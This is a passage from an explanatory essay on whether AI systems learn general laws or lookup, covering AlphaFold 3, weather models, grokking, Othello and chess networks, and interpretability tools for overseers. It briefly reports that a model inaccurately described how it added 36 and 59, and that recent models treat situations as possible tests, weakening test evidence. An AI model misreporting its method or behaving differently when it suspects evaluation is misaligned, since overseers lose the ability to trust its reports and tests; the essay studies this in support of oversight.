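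In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the pockets where proteins bind other molecules. One of their proteins, CDK2, binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the eleven amino acids that touch the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place. In a second version they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket, and in a third they replaced each amino acid with a very dissimilar one. AlphaFold 3 and three other models still put the ATP in or near its old pocket, in several cases with atoms overlapping.

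Physical simulations confirmed that most of these predictions were wrong. The ATP was in place 61% of the time in the original protein and never in the filled or dissimilar pockets. It was still in place 42% of the time with glycine, which makes that version weaker evidence against the models. Across 285 protein–ligand pairs, more than half of AlphaFold 3's originally correct predictions stayed the same whichever way the researchers disrupted the pocket. Among its confident predictions, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position, compared with 78% for intact pockets. The pocket evidently influences AlphaFold 3's predictions somewhat, but much less than it should.

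Masters and colleagues suspect that the models rely on their other inputs. Before predicting, most co-folding models retrieve related proteins from a database, and changing eleven amino acids probably doesn't alter which relatives they retrieve. The model then gets nearly the same evidence and gives nearly the same answer, which is close to lookup. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) provide some support for this in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They changed up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing disruptive substitutions. With 40% changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall shape for the average single-chain protein. ESMFold, which doesn't retrieve relatives, changed its predictions after far fewer substitutions.

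Related natural proteins often share a shape even when their sequences differ greatly, so an unchanged prediction isn't always wrong, and nobody made the altered proteins to check their shapes. The best evidence comes from 15 proteins known to switch shape when particular amino acids change. AlphaFold 3 mostly predicted the old shape for these as well. Its average confidence across the 200 proteins was still above the usual threshold for trusting a prediction when 20% of the amino acids were changed. KataGo's confidence similarly stayed high while its ring of stones was in danger.

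### New molecules in a familiar pocket

Drug researchers usually need to predict where a new molecule will bind to a protein, rather than what happens when a binding pocket is filled with phenylalanine. The evidence on how well models do this conflicts. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 protein–ligand structures published after the training cutoffs of four models, and concluded that the models largely memorize the positions of ligands.

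Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had unpublished structures of hundreds of molecules bound to Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19, and 489 were clear enough to use. AlphaFold 3 and a model called Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional program that scores positions by approximate physics. Success had no meaningful link to how closely a molecule resembled anything in the training data, and AlphaFold 3 placed some very unfamiliar molecules to within one ångström. The models extrapolated beyond their training data, and they did better than the program with more physics built into it.

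The protein itself was familiar, however, since up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoff. The models did badly when the protein took an unusual shape. In 19 of the structures, ligand binding had twisted part of the protein's backbone, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the twist in four of them. In another 20, a loop had swung open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in none of them.

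A preference for the usual pocket helps a model place ligands that bind there, as all of these did. It should help less in deciding whether a molecule binds at all. Indeed, in lists of candidate drugs for three other proteins, AlphaFold 3's confidence was worse than the conventional program's scores at separating real binders from false ones. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for a model called Boltz-2. Hasyim sampled the whole range of shapes the model can generate, including rare ones, and found physically sensible movements but a bias towards shapes near the training data. Freeborn's fractured understanding would look roughly like this in a protein model.

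### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Conventional weather forecasts come from programs that solve equations for the motion of the air. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather, and they are often more accurate. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested one such model, FourCastNet, on kinds of storms missing from its training data. They trained one version on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015. For the others, they removed Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, either worldwide or in a single ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

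All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual score didn't reveal that the version trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. But Sun and colleagues also found signs that training on one region's strong storms can help the model forecast those in another. The model had apparently learned something about strong cyclones that applied across regions, but not enough about how cyclones work to forecast strong ones after training only on weaker ones.

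A review of 73 studies, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), found only a handful that specifically examined record-breaking events. In one of them, AI models were mostly more accurate than the leading European physics-based model across all cases, but less accurate on events that broke the records of the training period. AI models also sometimes predicted the time and place of an event correctly but missed its physical details. In one case, they timed an event better but missed its extreme gradients. They may have timed it better because the weather front moved at a speed typical of the training data. If so, a forecaster shouldn't expect the same accuracy for a slower front.

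Newer studies argue that such comparisons were unfair to AI because they judged forecasts that give a single value. Suppose a town's record is 42°C and a model correctly finds a 10% chance of 45°C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 38°C. If it was trained to minimize squared error and must give one number, its best forecast is the average, 38.7°C, which is below the record even though the model has the odds right. *Beyond the record* (2026) therefore tests whether a forecast gives a meaningful probability to a record, and concludes that AI doesn't generally fail beyond historical extremes. For heat, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones and found that the AI models in operational use had a larger relative lead over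 the European physics-based system near cyclones than across the globe as a whole.

These results are good news for forecast users, but they don't overturn the FourCastNet result. A local record can be ordinary weather somewhere else, so the training data may include many such days from other places, and the newer cyclone study didn't remove strong storms from the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closer to overturning it. The training data for its rainfall model, StormGen, excluded the 96 most extreme storm episodes in the record, including Hurricane Harvey. Given only the first rainfall of each withheld storm and an instruction to continue it as an extreme one, StormGen produced many storms in the excluded range. That is extrapolation, though the instruction helped, and producing a plausible extreme storm is easier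 than forecasting which storm will become one.

### New in what respect?

An overseer who asks whether a system works "in new conditions" has to specify what is new to get a useful answer. A drug company can put some trust in AlphaFold 3 for a new molecule in a well-studied pocket, but should put much less in it for a mutated pocket, even if the confidence score is the same. A good test withholds training data that differs from the rest in the same way future cases will. For example, a weather service worried about hotter summers could retrain its model without the hottest ones on record and test it on those. This takes far more computation than checking the model's score on randomly chosen days, but few of those days would differ much from the training data.

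If a withheld-data test goes well, the overseer has a reason to extend trust in that direction, whether or not the system has learned a law. If no such data exist, evidence of a law becomes much more valuable because there is little else to go on, but it is still not a guarantee. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had used Newton's law to predict the position of Neptune, used it again to propose that another unseen planet caused an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for the planet for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity showed in 1915 that Newton's law is slightly wrong so close to the sun. The error is about a hundredth of a degree per century, so someone using the law to point a telescope at Mercury would hardly have noticed it.

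## Does looking inside the system settle the question?

An overseer who has no test data for the conditions ahead could instead look inside the system for a law. The two imaginary scientists from Chen and colleagues would expect different things from this. Dr Decode, who judges by inner structure, would expect inspection to decide cases that behaviour leaves open, such as two systems with the same score. Dr Benchmark, who judges by performance, would expect it at most to help predict how a system will do on questions nobody has asked yet. Either result would be useful to an overseer, if researchers can work out a network's method from its weights and activity. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to do this, has had its best results with very small networks.

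### A network that stopped memorizing

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 by combining rotations around a circle. The training data contained about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. The model had memorized these within about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

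To turn the combined rotation into an answer, the finished network scores every candidate c by turning back c steps and measuring how close that comes to the starting point. For the sum a + b, the score is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is how many times the rotation goes around the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for most others.

Addition modulo 7, as with days of the week, is small enough to work through. The answer to 5 + 4 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. With k = 1, candidate 2 scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. That gap is large enough to identify the right answer, but on a circle with 113 steps the neighbours would score 0.998, and a slight inaccuracy could give one of them the highest score. Repeating the calculation with several values of k and adding up the scores solves this problem.

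| Steps between candidate and right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

At each speed, a different wrong answer scores fairly close to the right one, so only the right answer has a high total. The real network used five speeds (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

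Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Deleting any one of the five waves from its output made its errors much worse, while deleting everything except the five waves slightly raised the probability it gave to the right answers. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change.

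Deleting the five waves at different points in training also showed that the network began switching to the general method before its test score improved. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it still did badly on new sums, but the deletion hurt its performance more and more on the sums it had memorized. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only when the training penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. An overseer with only the test score would have thought the network was just looking up answers long after that had stopped being true. The researchers could see the switch only in hindsight, though, because they had to know which five waves the finished network would use. They also could not predict when the jump would come.

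An overseer of this particular network wouldn't need to look inside it. A computer can check all 12,769 sums in a moment, and a network that gets them all right is reliable even if it is a lookup table. Inspection matters much more when there are too many questions to check, but it is also hardest in those cases.

A complete account of the method doesn't end the philosophical argument either. Beckmann and Queloz place the network in the top tier of their scheme, principled understanding. Hills would point out that it can't explain anything, and Searle that it only manipulates symbols. All of them could accept every measurement Nanda and colleagues made.

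### Sorting the numbers differently

Other networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a common description for them, but also recounts earlier findings that a change in training settings can produce a different circuit. The trigonometric method does appear in more than one design, however. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

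How networks multiply was harder to work out. They learn to multiply modulo a prime after the same kind of delay, but researchers who looked for a few waves inside them found nearly every frequency, so these networks seemed to use a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the extra frequencies to the researchers' analysis, which arranged the numbers in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. That order suits addition but not multiplication.

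The order that suits multiplication lists the numbers as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. So 5 is the fifth power of 3, and 4 is the fourth. Multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 9, subtracting 6 because the powers repeat every six steps, and taking the third power, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 5 × 4 = 20, which leaves 6 when divided by 7. Once the analysis puts the numbers in this order, the multiplication network shows a few clear waves, much like the addition network, because it multiplies by adding exponents.

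A failed inspection is therefore weak evidence that a network has no principled method. Mathematicians have known this ordering for centuries, yet researchers still took several years to try it on these networks. In a poorly understood subject, perhaps nobody knows which ordering to try.

### Adding 36 and 59

The arithmetic inside language models looks much less elegant. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, answered short problems such as 226 − 68. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, did most of the computation in the layers that produce the answer. Most of these neurons followed simple partial rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others when the first number was even. Each neuron slightly raised the chance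 of certain answers, and the model answered 158 because many neurons made that answer more likely.

To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero partly because other rules still supported the right answer. One model's training history was public, and the researchers found the same mixture at every stage they examined. Unlike in the modular addition network, they saw no sign that a general method had replaced it.

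The rules also did not predict well which problems a model would get wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable rules on average than the ones it got right, but those rules gave the right answer slightly less total support.

Such a mixture can be more than a set of shortcuts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one mechanism put the sum near 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and a third gave its last two digits as 95. The first two results are enough to find the sum, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92. Few people add this way, but the method always gives the exact sum if the estimate is off by less than five and the last digit is right.

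When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. It had probably learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and had learned to do addition separately. So an overseer shouldn't treat a model's description of its method as evidence of what it did. The steps a model writes out before its answer are somewhat better evidence, since later steps can use earlier ones, but they may still leave out what mattered.

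Newer systems may add numbers differently. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes carrying digit by digit awkward, and the researchers say a model that processes one digit at a time might learn another method. Current products can also write a short program to do the sum. The result is therefore more useful as evidence of what training tends to produce when nothing pushes it toward a single rule than as evidence of how newer systems add. It also fits Freeborn's picture of fractured understanding.

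### A board made of small rules

Othello networks show that a coherent picture of the subject and a collection of piecemeal rules can exist in the same system. In Othello, a player flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own, so one move can change much of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. They left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the network still made legal moves in those games.

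Researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, which are small separate programs meant to read a chosen fact from the network's activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activity value by a weight and adds up the results. Linear probes did badly at reading which squares were black and which were white. More complex probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, but a complex probe may itself be working out the board from the moves stored in the network.

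Another group, led by Neel Nanda, solved this by training linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. These probes were almost perfect. The network represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every move.

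Both groups then edited the network's internal representation of the board, for example by flipping a disc. The network chose moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. This is much better evidence than a successful probe alone, because it shows that the network uses this representation to choose its moves.

But when researchers examined individual neurons, they found many narrow rules. One updated certain squares only if a player had just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares held particular discs. Other neurons tracked how late in the game it was and favoured edge squares towards the end, when the network also seemed to rely less on its internal board. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the network may switch to rules of thumb when they require less computation. In the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalizes from a few new examples, an Othello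 network also often confused boards that had the same legal moves.

These findings are compatible because many local rules can together maintain a correct board, just as many clerks can keep an accurate ledger without any of them understanding the business. So an overseer who learns that the board can be read from inside a network still doesn't know whether the network's rules cover a very unusual position.

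### Looking ahead without a search program

Chess networks raise a different problem, because inspection has found something like search inside them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's network without its external search program. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers asked whether the network takes the rook's move into account when it chooses the knight's.

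Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, which makes this possible to test:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that changes the best move.
2. Run the network on the changed position and record its activity.
3. Run it on the original position, but copy in the recorded activity for a single square at a single layer.
4. Measure how much this lowers the probability of the right move.

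In a middle layer, copying in the activity for the third move's landing square had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential other square, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had changed, would have lowered it only to about 37%. The network was therefore using information stored on a square that would matter two moves later. Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries such information from the third move's square to the first's. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting the single number for this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, was enough to lower a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less.

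A probe could read the third move's landing square from the network's activity 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of its accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

The researchers had chosen about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, so the result may not apply to ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they showed look-ahead but not a comparison of alternatives. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found signs that the network considers several lines and looks up to seven moves ahead in some positions.

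Removing a chess program's external search doesn't remove all search if the network has learned to look ahead, which blurs the line between search and understanding. But Leela's network has only 15 layers and processes each position once, so it can't try thousands of candidates one after another and has to concentrate on a few promising lines. A person who thinks "if I give up the knight, the pawn must take it, and then the rook mates" is also looking ahead, and most people would say this person understands the position because they have worked out what depends on what. The number of candidates a system needs therefore matters more to an overseer than whether it searches at all.

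### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network often misses short checkmates, which an overseer who knew about this look-ahead might expect it to find reliably. They fed the activity after each layer directly into the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same criteria.

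Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate. In 87% the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. All the signs of look-ahead were still present, though somewhat weaker than in the solved puzzles. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of cases that estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network played.

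Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They changed the activity in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation. But with the same change, the network also solved about a third of another set of puzzles, which no layer had solved before, so the change can't have worked only by releasing suppressed answers. It probably also made the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

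The preference for safety usually helps. In a tournament between versions cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version without the last layer 1,670. The last layer therefore improves play greatly on average, but in some rare positions it replaces the right move, found by earlier layers, with a wrong one. With enough external search, Leela recovers the right move.

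Language models can fail in a similar way. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which circuits that respond to plausibility can override one that handles logical form correctly. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. Finding the logical circuit would be good evidence that the model can reason validly, but not that it will do so in a given case.

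Inspecting a network can suggest where it will fail under new conditions. Sandmann and colleagues found the forgotten puzzles by comparing the network's moves with known solutions, and explained them afterwards. Their explanation implies that the network will do worst where the best move looks dangerous, and the change they had tuned on one set of puzzles also worked on another. But the explanation doesn't give the network's failure rate in a given tournament, and neither Sandmann's group nor Nikankin and colleagues derived a failure rate from a network's inner workings without first testing its behaviour.

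### What the tools can miss

In the chess and Othello studies, researchers knew to look for h4 or "my discs" because they know the games. A language model may represent millions of things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a long list of possible features while using only a few at a time. They need it because language models appear to store more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many unrelated things.

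Sparse autoencoders found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but they may split one feature into several or merge one into another. They can also pick up statistical artefacts, and Heap and colleagues showed that they produce apparently interpretable features even from a network with random weights. A feature's label is therefore a hypothesis until somebody changes the feature and the model's behaviour changes as the label implies.

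These methods also cover only part of what a model does. Anthropic's method traces the circuits behind a particular prompt, so a trace of 36 + 59 does not show how the model adds in general, let alone how it gives medical advice. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined rules people would recognize, and even for short arithmetic problems, 9% of the important neurons fitted none of those rules. Orderly structure also does not guarantee reliable answers. The best model on the grid puzzles from Mondorf and colleagues grouped the puzzles sensibly but seldom solved one completely.

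One recent method covers a whole model without interpreting each part. Merullo and colleagues, as described by Beckmann and Queloz, measured how much small changes to a model's weights increase its average error over many inputs. Weights that store one quotation have little effect on this average because almost no inputs depend on them, unlike weights that serve a widely used method. When the researchers removed the parts with little average effect, the model largely lost its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text in front of it.

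This is closer to what an overseer wants than a single circuit is, because it separates something like lookup from something more general. If a model can no longer answer a hard question without these parts, memory probably played a large role. But if it still can, the answer could come from a shortcut that works on many inputs, because the method measures how widely a model uses its weights, not whether its reasoning is correct.

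### Using inspection to choose the tests

Recent models often treat their situation as a possible test, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Even when they don't, a behavioural test exposes a shortcut only if the tester varies the right cue, and so far testers have had to guess what that cue might be. Inspecting the system's internals can reduce this guesswork.

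Suppose a hospital is considering a system that detects pneumonia from X-rays. The portable X-ray machine leaves a mark on the film, but the staff have never thought about it. The system passes all their tests. An engineer then finds a feature inside the system that responds to the mark and raises the probability of a pneumonia diagnosis. The hospital now knows which test it missed and can run it by covering the mark on a few hundred films.

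The engineer's finding can't replace that test. The system may also have a sound model of the lungs, and the mark may decide the diagnosis only in doubtful cases, or it may override everything else, as the last layer of the chess network sometimes does. Testing the system on the covered films shows how many diagnoses change when the mark is hidden. If none do, the hospital still can't rule out that the system relies on other cues, because the engineer has examined only some of its features.
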